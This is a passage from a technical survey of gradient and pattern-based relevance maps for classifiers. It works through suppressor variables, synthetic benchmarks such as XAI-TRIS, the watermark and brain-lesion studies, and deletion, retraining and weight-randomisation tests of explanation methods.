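which is the filter of the best linear classifier. In the example, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the means differ by (1, 0). The difference of the scores is therefore (1, −1), with the suppressor credited in full.

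The individual score gradients are no better. At (3, 2) they are (−0.5, −1.5) for the first class and (−1.5, −0.5) for the second, so the first class's gradient is three times as large on x2 as on x1. By Bayes' rule, (−0.5, −1.5) is the sum of (−0.77, −1.23), the slope of log p(x), and (0.27, −0.27), the slope of the first class's log-probability given x. Most of this perfectly aligned gradient therefore reflects the fact that inputs nearer to the centre of the data are more common, whatever their class.

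A method that needs less computation to get an accurate density has the same difficulty. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds an extra class of uniform noise to the training data. For the best classifier, a class's logit minus the noise logit equals the true log-density of that class plus a constant, so g cancels and score matching is unnecessary. The gradient of this difference at (3, 2) would again be (−0.5, −1.5).

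A perfect density contains the information that the filter lacks, but the slopes alone don't provide it. The matrix of second derivatives of each log-density is −C⁻¹, which determines C. Multiplying the difference of the scores by C then gives the pattern, μ1 − μ2 = (1, 0).

The problem also occurs with nonlinear boundaries. Gjølbye and colleagues constructed three features, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the class is the sign of s1 s2. The best classifier takes the sign of (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The gradient of this product is (s2, s1, s1 − s2), which equals (1, 2, 1) for s1 = 2 and s2 = 1, so the suppressor x3 gets as much relevance as x1.

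### Gradients off the data manifold

Like softmax, the training data leave the classifier's gradients partly undetermined. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and researchers often assume that they lie near a curved surface of far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. At each image, the tangent space contains the directions in which the image can change slightly and remain natural. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that training determines the classifier's slope only along these directions.

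They proved that for any classifier and any chosen target, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on the whole manifold but has a gradient close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most the dimension of the manifold divided by the number of pixels. In their loan example, a model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) changes no decision about a real applicant. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look negligible. Unlike adding g to the logits, this change alters the predictions for impossible inputs, so explaining probabilities instead of logits doesn't prevent the manipulation.

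Anders and colleagues propose projecting the map onto the tangent space, which removes the undetermined part. In tests on small images, the projected maps were less noisy and much harder to manipulate, but projection does not remove suppressors. If the running example gains a third feature that always equals x2, the weights (1, −1, 0) and (1, 99, −100) give the same output on all real data, and projection turns both into (1, −0.5, −0.5). This removes the manipulation, but the two copies of the suppressor keep their combined weight of −1. In the original two-feature example, the data fill the whole plane, so projection changes nothing.

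Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a map lies in the tangent space. They generated 1,024-pixel images of digits from a model with 10 underlying dimensions, so they knew the tangent space exactly. They divided the length of the map's projection onto the tangent space by the length of the full map, a ratio that is about 0.1 for a random map. The ratio was 0.31 for the gradient of an ordinary network, 0.40 for gradient times input, and 0.68 for the gradient after adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to cause errors. In the ordinary network, the ratio rose quickly early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

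In a user study, participants compared the parts of digit maps inside and outside the tangent space. They found the inside part more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the outside part. When shown two randomly chosen maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger fraction inside the tangent space by 315 to 143. The study shows that people see structure in such maps, but a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured. Bordt and colleagues therefore call alignment with the tangent space necessary but not sufficient. They also proved that a classifier with perfect test accuracy can have gradients orthogonal to the manifold for almost half of the data.

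In their appendix, they find that the steep fall in density away from the manifold, which is the same for every class, can dominate the slope of Srinivas and Fleuret's density. They suggest matching the logits to log [p(x | i) / p(x)] instead. By Bayes' rule, this equals log p(i | x) plus a constant, so its slope is the gradient of the log-probability, which is (0.27, −0.27) at (3, 2). The correction therefore gives the filter again.

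Later work has applied these ideas in other settings. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) fine-tuned a face-recognition network to align its gradients with the manifold, after which the gradients followed facial features. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes an argument very similar to Anders and colleagues' about the internal activations of language models.

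### Gradients that look like objects

Networks trained to resist perturbations often have gradients that closely resemble the object in the image. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) attribute this to the networks being more robust to changes that move an image off the data manifold than to changes along it. They prove that, for very small noise, a gradient lies along the manifold exactly when the network is insensitive to changes off it. A penalty on the gradient shrinks the slope off the manifold first, because it treats all directions alike but only the slope along the manifold helps to fit the labels.

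They trained networks of increasing robustness on CIFAR-10 and compared their gradients with the scores of a diffusion model, using a measure of visual similarity. Weakly robust networks were accurate, but their gradients looked like noise. At intermediate levels of robustness, accuracy remained high and the similarity peaked. With still more regularisation, the networks stopped responding to changes along the manifold, and accuracy and similarity both dropped. For the main comparison, they summed the logit gradients over all classes. Predictions depend only on differences between logits, which do not determine this sum, so the similarity reflects the effect of training on the network more than how the network classifies images. They found no qualitative difference when they used single classes, whose logit gradients also depend on g.

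Srinivas and colleagues go further and state that the gradients of an optimal classifier mark only the signal. They define the signal as the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves the rest independent of the class, and the distractor as the rest. In the two-class example this makes x1 the signal and x2 the distractor, yet the optimal gradient points along (1, −1). Their proof assumes that the distractor's part of the score is the same for every class, but in the example it is −1.5 for the first class and −0.5 for the second. On its own, x2 is independent of the class, but for a given x1, a higher x2 makes the second class more likely. The proof would work if signal and distractor were independent within each class.

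A supporting argument for linear models has the same gap. The argument is that a feature uncorrelated with the label should receive zero weight, but this is not true of suppressors.

They tested a known distractor by placing a letter A above or below each handwritten digit and adding noise to one or the other. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. As in Montavon and colleagues' two-digit experiment, the distractor never overlaps the signal, so the network doesn't need to cancel it. In the running example, by contrast, noise on x2 changes the optimal log-odds exactly as much as equal noise on x1.

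## Test images whose generative model is known

Stefan Haufe's group has built test images in which the signal and the distractor overlap. The researchers write the generative model themselves, so they know which pixels vary with the class and can check whether a relevance map marks any other pixels as relevant.

Such a check needs a rule for which pixels should receive relevance. Haufe and colleagues state a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it marks as important is statistically associated with the target, meaning that the feature's value alone carries some information about the target. In the running example, x1 is associated with y and x2 is not, so x2 must receive zero relevance. Researchers disagree on whether a relevance map should meet this requirement, since the model does depend on x2. Meeting it is also not enough,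 because a map of zeros would pass, and so would a map that marks informative features the model ignores.

### The two-class analysis

Wilming and colleagues worked out which methods meet the requirement in a problem small enough to solve by hand. There are two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and two features:

x1 = y + η1, x2 = η2.

The noise terms η1 and η2 are Gaussian, with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c. The weights of the best classifier are proportional to

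(1, −c s1/s2).

With c = 0.8, s1² = 0.8 and s2² = 0.5, the weights scaled to unit length are about (0.70, −0.71), so the suppressor, x2, has the slightly larger weight in magnitude. This weight is justified because adding x2 to x1 raises accuracy from 87 to 97 per cent, even though x2 alone does no better than guessing.

Some of the methods in the analysis are new here. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs at points near the input and reports the weights of that model. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the data set and measures how much the error grows. A partial dependence plot shows the average output at each value of a feature when the other features vary as usual, regardless of that value. An M-plot averages only over inputs that actually have that value, and FIRM measures how much the M-plot's average varies. For the numbers above, the results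 are as follows:

| Method | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | −0.71, or proportional to it |
| z-rule, integrated gradients from zero, marginal Shapley value | −0.71 times x2 |
| Partial dependence plot | Slope of −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | Squared error grows by 0.51 |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | Changes x2 slightly more than x1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | Not zero |
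| Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | 0 |
| M-plot | Flat |
| FIRM | 0 |
| Shapley value of the explained variance, with a single model | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to the use of the data's correlations. The covariance of x2 with the output shows how this works. It has one part that comes through x1, whose noise resembles x2, and one that comes through x2's own weight:

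0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5 ≈ 0.

The weights contain only the −0.711. The number that offsets it, the covariance of 0.506 between the two features, is in the data.

Using the correlations isn't enough to give the suppressor zero relevance, though, since conditional Shapley values use them too and still credit it. The methods that return zero also relate x2 alone to the output or the target. A conditional Shapley value additionally measures what x2 contributes once x1 is known, which is the only time a suppressor contributes. The last row of the table depends on the same distinction. With a single model, each feature's share of the explained variance is its weight times its correlation with the target, which is zero for x2. The original version of the method instead fits a new model for every subset of features. In the example, adding x2 to x1 raises the explained variance from one half to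 all of it, so the original version would give the suppressor a quarter of the explained variance.

### Linear images

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) extends the problem to images of 8 by 8 pixels. Each image is the sum of a signal pattern multiplied by the class (1 or −1), a distractor pattern multiplied by a random number, and noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal pattern has blobs in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor pattern has blobs in the upper left and upper right corners. The upper left corner therefore corresponds to x1, and the upper right corner, which contains distractor but no signal, corresponds to x2.

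They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained logistic regression on them. They scored each map by the probability that a random signal pixel receives more relevance than a random other pixel, so 0.5 is chance. With no signal in the data, every method scored about 0.5. At the highest signal strength, where the classifiers were almost perfect, the pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution scored close to 1. LIME and two permutation methods scored around 0.6, and SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition and layer-wise relevance propagation were in between.

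Some methods, including relevance propagation, gave the upper right corner more relevance than the lower left, where the signal appears almost undisturbed. The suppressors received even more relevance when the researchers removed the lower left blob. Without that blob, the classifier had to extract the signal from the corner where the distractor also appears.

The best-performing methods had an advantage because the data follow the linear model that the pattern formula assumes, and the true pattern serves as the correct answer. PatternNet and PatternAttribution also produced maps for single images that barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map, because they use the same learned direction for every input. This does not hurt their results here, since the signal is always in the same place.

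Wilming and colleagues suggest a practical compromise: keep only the features that a conventional method credits and that are also associated with the target. In the running example, this removes x2 from the z-rule's map of (3, −2), but x1 keeps its relevance of 3, which still includes the distractor's contribution.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the approach to tasks that a linear classifier can't solve. Each data set has 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, in which a faint tetromino, a shape made of four square blocks, lies on a noisy background. There are four tasks, of which later work has mostly used three:

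- LIN: a T near the top left indicates one class, and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- XOR: every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. In one class the two shapes match, and in the other they differ.
- RIGID: a T or an L appears at a random position, turned by a random multiple of 90 degrees.

In the fourth task, the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it. The background is white noise (independent across pixels), smoothed noise, or a photograph from ImageNet.

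Background pixels are useless to the classifier in white noise, but smoothing the noise turns them into suppressors. Smoothing replaces each noise value with a weighted average of the values around it, here with Gaussian weights whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. Neighbouring pixels become correlated because their averages draw on mostly the same values. Away from the image borders, the noise correlation between two pixels at a distance r is exp(−r²/400), so one pixel accounts for 88 per cent of the noise variance in another five pixels away. If one lies inside the tetromino and the other just outside it, the pair is nearly the running example. The inner pixel is signal plus noise, and the outer pixel is almost the same noise without the signal, so a classifier can subtract the outer pixel from the inner one to remove most of the noise.

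The accuracies suggest that the classifiers did this. On the LIN task, logistic regression reached 90 per cent accuracy in white noise with the signal weighted at 0.03. In smoothed noise, it reached 100 per cent with the signal weighted at only 0.02.

Clark and colleagues compared sixteen explanation methods on three kinds of classifier. One of their scores is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the tetromino pixels. It doesn't penalize a map for leaving out some of these pixels, since a classifier may not need them all. In most cases the maps were worse in smoothed noise than in white noise, most clearly on the RIGID task. The results varied so much between tasks and classifiers that Clark and colleagues name no best method. Two networks with similar accuracy could also receive very different maps.

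PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on LIN, as in the earlier linear study, and were the best methods on XOR. They did worse on RIGID, where the shapes move. Every XOR image contains both shapes in the same two places, so a method that returned the same map for every image would score well. Their success on XOR is therefore weak evidence that they handle nonlinear classifiers.

The comparison also included filters that never use the classifier. One of them, the Laplace filter, is a simple edge detector that marks pixels that differ from the average of their neighbours. On RIGID and XOR with smoothed backgrounds, it beat nearly all the explanation methods, probably because smoothed noise hardly changes from one pixel to the next, so the filter responds almost only to the outline of the tetromino. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the RIGID results. The networks needed a strong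 signal to learn this task (a weight of 0.375 in smoothed noise), which made the shapes unusually easy to see. A map can therefore score high on RIGID by showing the visible object, whether or not it explains the classifier.

### What counts as signal in the XOR task

In the XOR task, the T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, and the same is true of the L, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Under the statistical association property stated above, the correct map would be empty. Clark and colleagues still count the pixels of both shapes as signal, which is reasonable because the two shapes together determine the class. However, they mistakenly describe this as equivalent to the single-feature definition.

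Once features can qualify in combination, however, statistical dependence no longer separates signal from suppressors. Let y and e be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

x1 = y e, x2 = e.

Here x2 is a distractor that sometimes reverses the signal in x1, and a classifier recovers y as x1 x2. The XOR task has the same data, with x1 and x2 as the signs of the two shapes, but there x2 is half of the signal instead of a suppressor. Because the joint distribution of x1, x2 and y is identical, no one could tell the two descriptions apart from any amount of data. The benchmark has a correct answer only because its designers chose a generative model.

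### PatternLocal

PatternNet's difficulties with nonlinear tasks led Gjølbye and colleagues to fit a new pattern for each input. Their method, PatternLocal, first uses LIME or a similar method to approximate the classifier near the input by a linear model with weights w. It then goes back to the training data, gives the examples close to the input more weight, and regresses each feature on the linear model's output, ỹ = w·x. The result is

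a = Cov(x, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where both the covariance and the variance use the closeness weights, and λ keeps the result stable when few examples are nearby. If all examples count equally, λ is zero and the classifier is linear, this is the original filter-to-pattern conversion. Like that conversion, it returns a direction in the input and not shares of the output.

Their demonstration uses the earlier three-feature example, x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, where the gradient at s1 = 2 and s2 = 1 was (1, 2, 1). The covariance of the suppressor x3 with the linear model's output is

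Var(d) × (w1 − w2 + w3) = Var(d) × (1 − 2 + 1) = 0.

The condition w1 − w2 + w3 = 0 holds at every input because the best classifier's output does not depend on d. The other two entries are w1 and w2, so PatternLocal returns a multiple of (1, 2, 0), where the zero is the suppressor's share.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, without the closeness weights. With Gaussian weights one unit wide, and with s1, s2 and d all of variance 1, the result is about (0.58, 0.92, 0.17). As the weighting gets narrower, the correlations between features vanish among the nearby examples, and the result approaches the gradient again. In line with this, Gjølbye and colleagues found a value of almost zero, not exactly zero, in their simulation. The weighting has to be wide enough to pick up the correlations but narrow enough for the linear approximation to hold.

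PatternLocal also requires a given position to mean roughly the same thing in all the training images, because it regresses each pixel or patch across many of them. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this alignment realistic for medical scans taken from standard angles but doubtful for ordinary photographs. The method also needs access to representative training data, which may be private.

The researchers compared PatternLocal with other explanation methods and two edge filters on the LIN, XOR and RIGID tests from XAI-TRIS. PatternLocal was clearly the best on XOR, and on RIGID with white noise. On RIGID with smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but the edge filters did as well or better. In another XOR test, on smaller images, the researchers gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse while PatternLocal stayed about the same, as one would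 expect if it removes suppressors.

The comparison somewhat favored PatternLocal, the new method. The researchers tuned the methods on validation images so that the maps came as close as possible to the known signal, which nobody can do with real data. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while five of the competitors, including both filters, had none.

### Artificial lesions in real brain scans

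The second test of PatternLocal used more realistic images, from a benchmark by Oliveira and colleagues (2024). They took magnetic resonance scans of healthy adults and inserted three to five artificial lesions into each slice. The lesions in a slice are either all compact or all irregular, and their shape determines the slice's class. The brain tissue is real, but the exact lesion pixels are known because the lesions were inserted artificially.

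Gjølbye and colleagues divided each slice into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, because 2,500 training images are too few to fit a pattern over 16,384 separate pixels. They explained a convolutional network whose accuracy was above 90 per cent. In the table, distance measures how far the relevance would have to move to cover the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. Lower numbers are better in every column.

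| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, relevance above 0.9 only | Share outside the lesions, relevance above 0.9 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 100% |

Over the whole map, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and worse than every other method, including both edge filters. It had the shortest distance only when the researchers kept just the strongest relevance, which they consider closer to how people read such maps. Even then, more than four fifths of its relevance fell outside the lesions. Integrated gradients put less relevance outside them on average, though its results varied enormously between slices. Superpixels partly explain PatternLocal's result, because a patch that only overlaps a lesion also covers healthy tissue. Still,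 these numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks.

The lesions raise the same question as the XOR task. Both classes contain lesions and differ only in the lesions' shape, which depends mostly on the boundary, so counting every lesion pixel as signal is a convention.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

If an edge filter can compete with explanation methods, those methods may be responding to whatever stands out in an image. Clark and colleagues tested this in a study of translucent watermarks, which Haufe and colleagues cite as evidence of this bias. In a well-known 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues had found that layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common in pictures of horses than in pictures of cars, and many readers took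 the result as proof that the method reveals what a network has learned.

The new study added the missing controls. It used 4,800 pictures of cats and as many of dogs. In the confounded version, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version on none. The networks trained on the confounded pictures relied on the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92 per cent of the time on pictures with the same bias, but only 79 per cent on balanced ones.

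Clark and colleagues then produced maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods. They divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, whichever version the network had learned from. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variance in the ratio, while whether it had been informative or merely balanced in training accounted for 2 to 3 per cent. A bright watermark in such a map is therefore almost no evidence of whether the network was using a shortcut. A Laplace filter applied to the raw pictures gave similar maps.

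The reversed pixel coding changes the pixel values but not the edges, which helped to separate their effects. With it, three of the methods (integrated gradients, a Shapley variant and the ε-rule) mostly gave the watermark less relevance than the same area had without it, so they had been following the pixel values. This fits the linear formulas, in which all three multiply by the input or by its distance from a baseline. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the watermark more relevance, which suggests that they follow edges. A second experiment, which brightened or darkened whole pictures of animals and vehicles, gave a similar result. Every method except deconvolution assigned more relevance to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been informative in training.

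The researchers conclude that the maps depend mainly on the test image and are largely independent of the model. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. The watermark received the most relevance in the maps for networks trained without it, but it also disturbed those networks. Their ranking of dogs above cats fell from 90 to 87 per cent on balanced pictures, and to 85 per cent on confounded ones. Some of the relevance on the watermark may therefore correctly describe how these networks behave. A network trained on balanced pictures may likewise need the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the animal underneath. The researchers also took absolute values, so their ratio can't show whether a map counted the watermark as evidence for "dog" or against it. They did establish that the size of the relevance hardly distinguishes informative features from uninformative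 ones, a distinction that the statistical association property requires.

### Do synthetic images tell us about real ones?

An obvious objection to these benchmarks is that classifying tetrominoes is unlike classifying real photographs, which have no single signal pattern and whose distractors aren't Gaussian. Clark and colleagues concede in the XAI-TRIS paper that a test stricter than the real task could lead someone to reject a useful method. Wilming and colleagues say that how much suppressors matter in practice is hard to estimate and may differ greatly between fields.

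Haufe and colleagues reply that a benchmark can refute a method even though it can't fully validate one. If users assume that the features a method highlights are related to the target, a single well-understood counterexample shows that the assumption needs further justification. They add that such counterexamples aren't exotic, since lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the one of interest could all act as suppressors in photographs. Real images can't settle the matter, because nobody knows the correct relevance map for them.

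This reply is convincing for the negative results. It is less useful to someone choosing a method, because the rankings don't carry over even from one benchmark to another. PatternAttribution ranked first on XOR but did poorly on RIGID, and PatternLocal ranked at the top on XAI-TRIS but near the bottom on the complete lesion maps. Wilming and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers in each field simulate data resembling their own, with a known signal, before trusting a method.

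The lesion and watermark studies insert a known part into real images, so their generative model is only partly known. The rest of the image has unknown relations to the class. Even in networks trained without watermarks, Clark and colleagues found small differences between cats and dogs in the relevance of the watermark's area. They also found small differences in the output of the Laplace filter, so the two sets of photographs differ there for other reasons. The statistical association property is also of limited use in such images, because it sets a definite value, zero, only for features that are completely independent of the target. If x2 depends even slightly on y, it may receive any amount of relevance, and in a large collection of photographs most pixels probably have at least a slight association with the class.

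## Whether relevance maps can be judged without a model of the data

Nobody knows the true signal in an ordinary photograph, so researchers usually judge relevance maps with tests that need only the classifier and some images. They delete pixels, retrain the classifier or randomise its weights, and measure the effect. They can learn some things about a map this way, but not whether it shows the signal, and there is a short proof of why for linear models.

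### One model, many correct maps

Take a linear model with weights w and choose any direction u for which w·u = 1. Then construct data

x = u y + d,

where the distractor d is independent of y and varies in every direction orthogonal to w, but in no other direction. The output is

w·x = y (w·u) + w·d = y,

so the model predicts y without error. No other weights can do this. A vector v that also predicted y perfectly would need v·d = 0 for every possible d, which makes v a multiple of w, and v·u = 1 then leaves only w itself. The best model is therefore w for every choice of u.

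Looking at the input doesn't help either. For any input x, set y = w·x and d = x − u y. Then d is orthogonal to w, so each of these data sets could have produced x, with the same output y. But the pattern is u, so the correct relevance, w ⊙ u y, is different for each u.

With w = (1, −1), the distractor is e times (1, 1), and u can be any pair of numbers whose difference u1 − u2 is 1. Three choices give these results for the input (3, 2), where y = 1:

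| Signal in | Data | Pattern | Distractor | Correct relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 = y + e, x2 = e | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (1, 0) |
| x2 | x1 = e, x2 = e − y | (0, −1) | (3, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Both | x1 = e + y/2, x2 = e − y/2 | (0.5, −0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The running example has its signal in x1. When the signal is in x2, the features swap roles and x1 becomes the suppressor.

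Each of the three maps adds up to 1, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Every complete map is correct for some data set, as long as no weight is zero and the output isn't zero. If the shares r_i add up to the output y, the map is correct for data with the pattern u_i = r_i/(w_i y), which satisfies w·u = 1. Even the z-rule's map, (3, −2), is correct if x1 = 3y + e and x2 = 2y + e, since the input (3, 2) then comes from y = 1 and e = 0.

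The three data sets have different covariances. With y and e standard normal, x1 has variances of 2, 1 and 1.25, and x2 has variances of 1, 2 and 1.25. The conversion from filters to patterns uses these numbers and returns the right pattern each time. So the model of the data can be as small as a covariance matrix, which one can estimate from unlabelled inputs.

The third case includes the earlier example of two independent features, where the same weights combine separate pieces of evidence instead of cancelling a distractor. Haufe and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to argue that nobody can interpret even a linear model without knowing how its features are related.

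### What axioms leave open

Another way to choose a map without data is to state properties that every good explanation should have. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) examines three popular ones. The first is completeness with a fixed baseline x', which integrated gradients satisfies. The second is sensitivity, which requires zero relevance for a feature that never affects the output. The third is linearity, which requires the map for a sum of two models to be the sum of their maps.

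For a linear model, these properties leave only one formula. Consider the term w1 x1 as a model by itself. The other features don't affect it, so by sensitivity they receive nothing, and by completeness x1 receives the whole change, w1 (x1 − x'1). Linearity then adds up the terms, so feature j of the full model receives

w_j (x_j − x'_j).

This is the formula for integrated gradients, so only the baseline is left to choose. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider smooth non-linear models whose maps don't jump when the model changes slightly. They prove that the map equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose bound grows with the model's curvature.

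At the input (3, 2), the baselines (2, 2), (3, 3) and (2.5, 2.5) produce the three correct maps, so the axioms allow all three maps. Across many inputs, however, the axioms rule out the correct answer for the running example, because x2 should always receive zero relevance and no fixed baseline can achieve this.

For the model x1 − x2, the learned pattern always gives x2 zero relevance, which violates linearity. At (3, 2), the map is (3, 0) if the model is x1 alone and (0, −2) if it is −x2 alone. Linearity requires the map for x1 − x2 to be the sum of these, (3, −2), but the learned pattern gives (1, 0). Linearity thus prevents a feature's relevance from depending on what the other terms cancel.

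Taimeskhanov and Garreau also find the three axioms too restrictive, though for other reasons, and keep only linearity. They build maps from simple models that output 1 inside a rectangular region and 0 outside it. In their introductory version, a feature's relevance is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly over their range. This average treats every combination of pixel values as equally likely, which is a model of the data, and a poor one for photographs, although they describe it as assuming no prior over the inputs. With features that range from −5 to 5, it again gives (3, −2).

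*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." It also argues that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. This is true when the map's purpose is unspecified. But if the map is meant to show where the signal is in (3, 2), the answer doesn't depend on preference, because whether x1 or x2 contains the signal is a fact about the data.

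### Deleting pixels from one image

Samek and colleagues turned the deletion test into a general procedure for photographs in 2015. The later test of PatternAttribution resembles it, except that Samek and colleagues replaced the patches with random values instead of their mean colour. If f0 is the original class score and fk is the score after k replacements, the result for one image is

[(f0 − f0) + (f0 − f1) + … + (f0 − fL)] / (L + 1).

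They averaged this over 5,040 images from each of three collections. Higher is better, and layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest average on all three.

In the linear example, setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 3, and setting x2 to 0 raises it by 2. This matches the z-rule's map, which assigns them relevances of 3 and −2. The effects are the same in all three data sets because the calculation uses only the weights and the input.

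A map that ranks x1 first produces the outputs 1, −2 and 0, so its test result is (0 + 3 + 1)/3 = 4/3. A map that ranks x2 first produces 1, 3 and 0, so its result is −1/3. The maps (1, 0) and (3, −2) tie because both rank x1 first, although they assign the suppressor different relevance. The map (0, 1) gets −1/3 even in the data set where it is correct.

Samek and colleagues say that their test gives relevance propagation no artificial advantage, because it doesn't rely on relevances adding up to the output. But for a linear model, deletion to zero and the z-rule are the same calculation. With other replacement values, the average fall in the score equals the relevance from integrated gradients with the mean of those values as the baseline. The choice of replacement values therefore affects the test in the same way that the choice of baseline affects a map. Samek and colleagues chose uniformly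 random values because a region should count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

They also want maps to be sparse, which they measured by the size of the compressed image file. In the example, sparsity favours (1, 0) and (0, 1) over (0.5, 0.5), even when both features contain the signal.

A deletion test can still show that a map poorly predicts the classifier's responses. If deleting the top-ranked patches lowers the score no more than deleting random ones, the ranking has failed for that kind of deletion. Gradient maps failed this way on one of the three collections, whose photographs came from a different source than the classifier's training images.

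### Permuting features and retraining

Other tests measure how much the error grows over a whole data set. One can set a feature to zero, permute its values among the examples, or remove it and train a new model. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for x1 and x2:

| Test | Signal in x1 | Signal in x2 | Signal in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
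| Permute | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Remove and retrain | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) |

Setting a feature to zero removes its term from the output, so the error rises by the mean square of that term. Permuting also adds an unrelated value of the same size, which doubles the increase. These tests respond to the data, and in each data set with one informative feature, they rank that feature first. But they always give the suppressor half the informative feature's score rather than zero.

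The informative feature doesn't always come first, either. Suppose the data contain two identical features equal to y + e and one suppressor equal to e. The shortest weight vector that predicts y is (½, ½, −1). Setting one of the copies to zero raises the error by 0.5, while setting the suppressor to zero raises it by 1. The increases are 1 and 2 if the feature is permuted instead, and 0 and 0.5 if the model is retrained without it, so the suppressor ranks first in all three tests.

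*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the retraining test for relevance maps, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Without retraining, a network may fail only because it has never seen images with removed pixels. The benchmark trains five networks for each explanation method and each fraction of removed pixels. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed constant until removal reached the informative features, at 75 per cent.

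A fall in accuracy shows that the removed pixels contained something useful that the remaining pixels can't replace. This may be information about a distractor, as with x2. If accuracy doesn't fall, the new network can do without those pixels, but the original network may still have depended on them. According to the benchmark paper itself, if features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

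Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in ROAR. They processed finished maps without using the model or the data, and the ROAR results often improved. Such processing can't add information about the model, by the data processing inequality, so a better ROAR result isn't enough to show that a map contains more of it. Blurrier maps did better on three image collections, and the same happened with ROAD, a variant of the test. This may be because neighbouring pixels are nearly copies of each other, like the two identical features above. Removing a whole area removes the copies too, while removing scattered pixels leaves them in place.

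### Randomising the weights

Sixt and others replaced trained weights of VGG-16 with random ones and found that PatternAttribution's maps hardly depended on the later layers. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomised can't describe what the network learned.

Suppose we replace the weights (1, −1) in the running example with (0.5, 1), so that the output at (3, 2) becomes 3.5:

| Rule | Trained weights | Random weights |
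|---|---|---|
| z | (3, −2) | (1.5, 2) |
| w² | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 2.8) |
| Learned direction | (1, 0) | (1.4, 2.1) |

All three maps change, so all three rules pass the randomisation test, although they disagree about the trained model. The test is easy to pass, but failing it is serious. The edge filters that did so well on moving tetrominoes would fail because they never use the classifier. A randomisation test can therefore catch a fault that tests on images with a known signal may miss.

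### Changing the world instead of the input

All these deletion tests change the numbers that enter a program. Haufe and colleagues ask what would happen if someone instead changed the things in the world that those numbers represent. Suppose x2 is the lighting in a photograph, which also brightens the object, so that x1 = y + x2. Switching off the light changes the input from (3, 2) to (1, 0), and the output is still 1. They question whether it makes sense to say that the model "uses" x2 at all in such a case.

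The answer is different if x2 is a second electrode that records the same heartbeat as the first. Detaching it changes the input from (3, 2) to (3, 0), and the output rises to 3. x2 can have exactly the same joint distribution with x1 and y whether it is the light or the electrode, so no amount of passively collected data would distinguish the two cases. A test of this kind requires knowledge of what causes what. Martin and Haufe consider it implausible that any combination of a model and purely observational data could fully remove the influence of suppressors from explanations, except in methods that look at one feature at a time.

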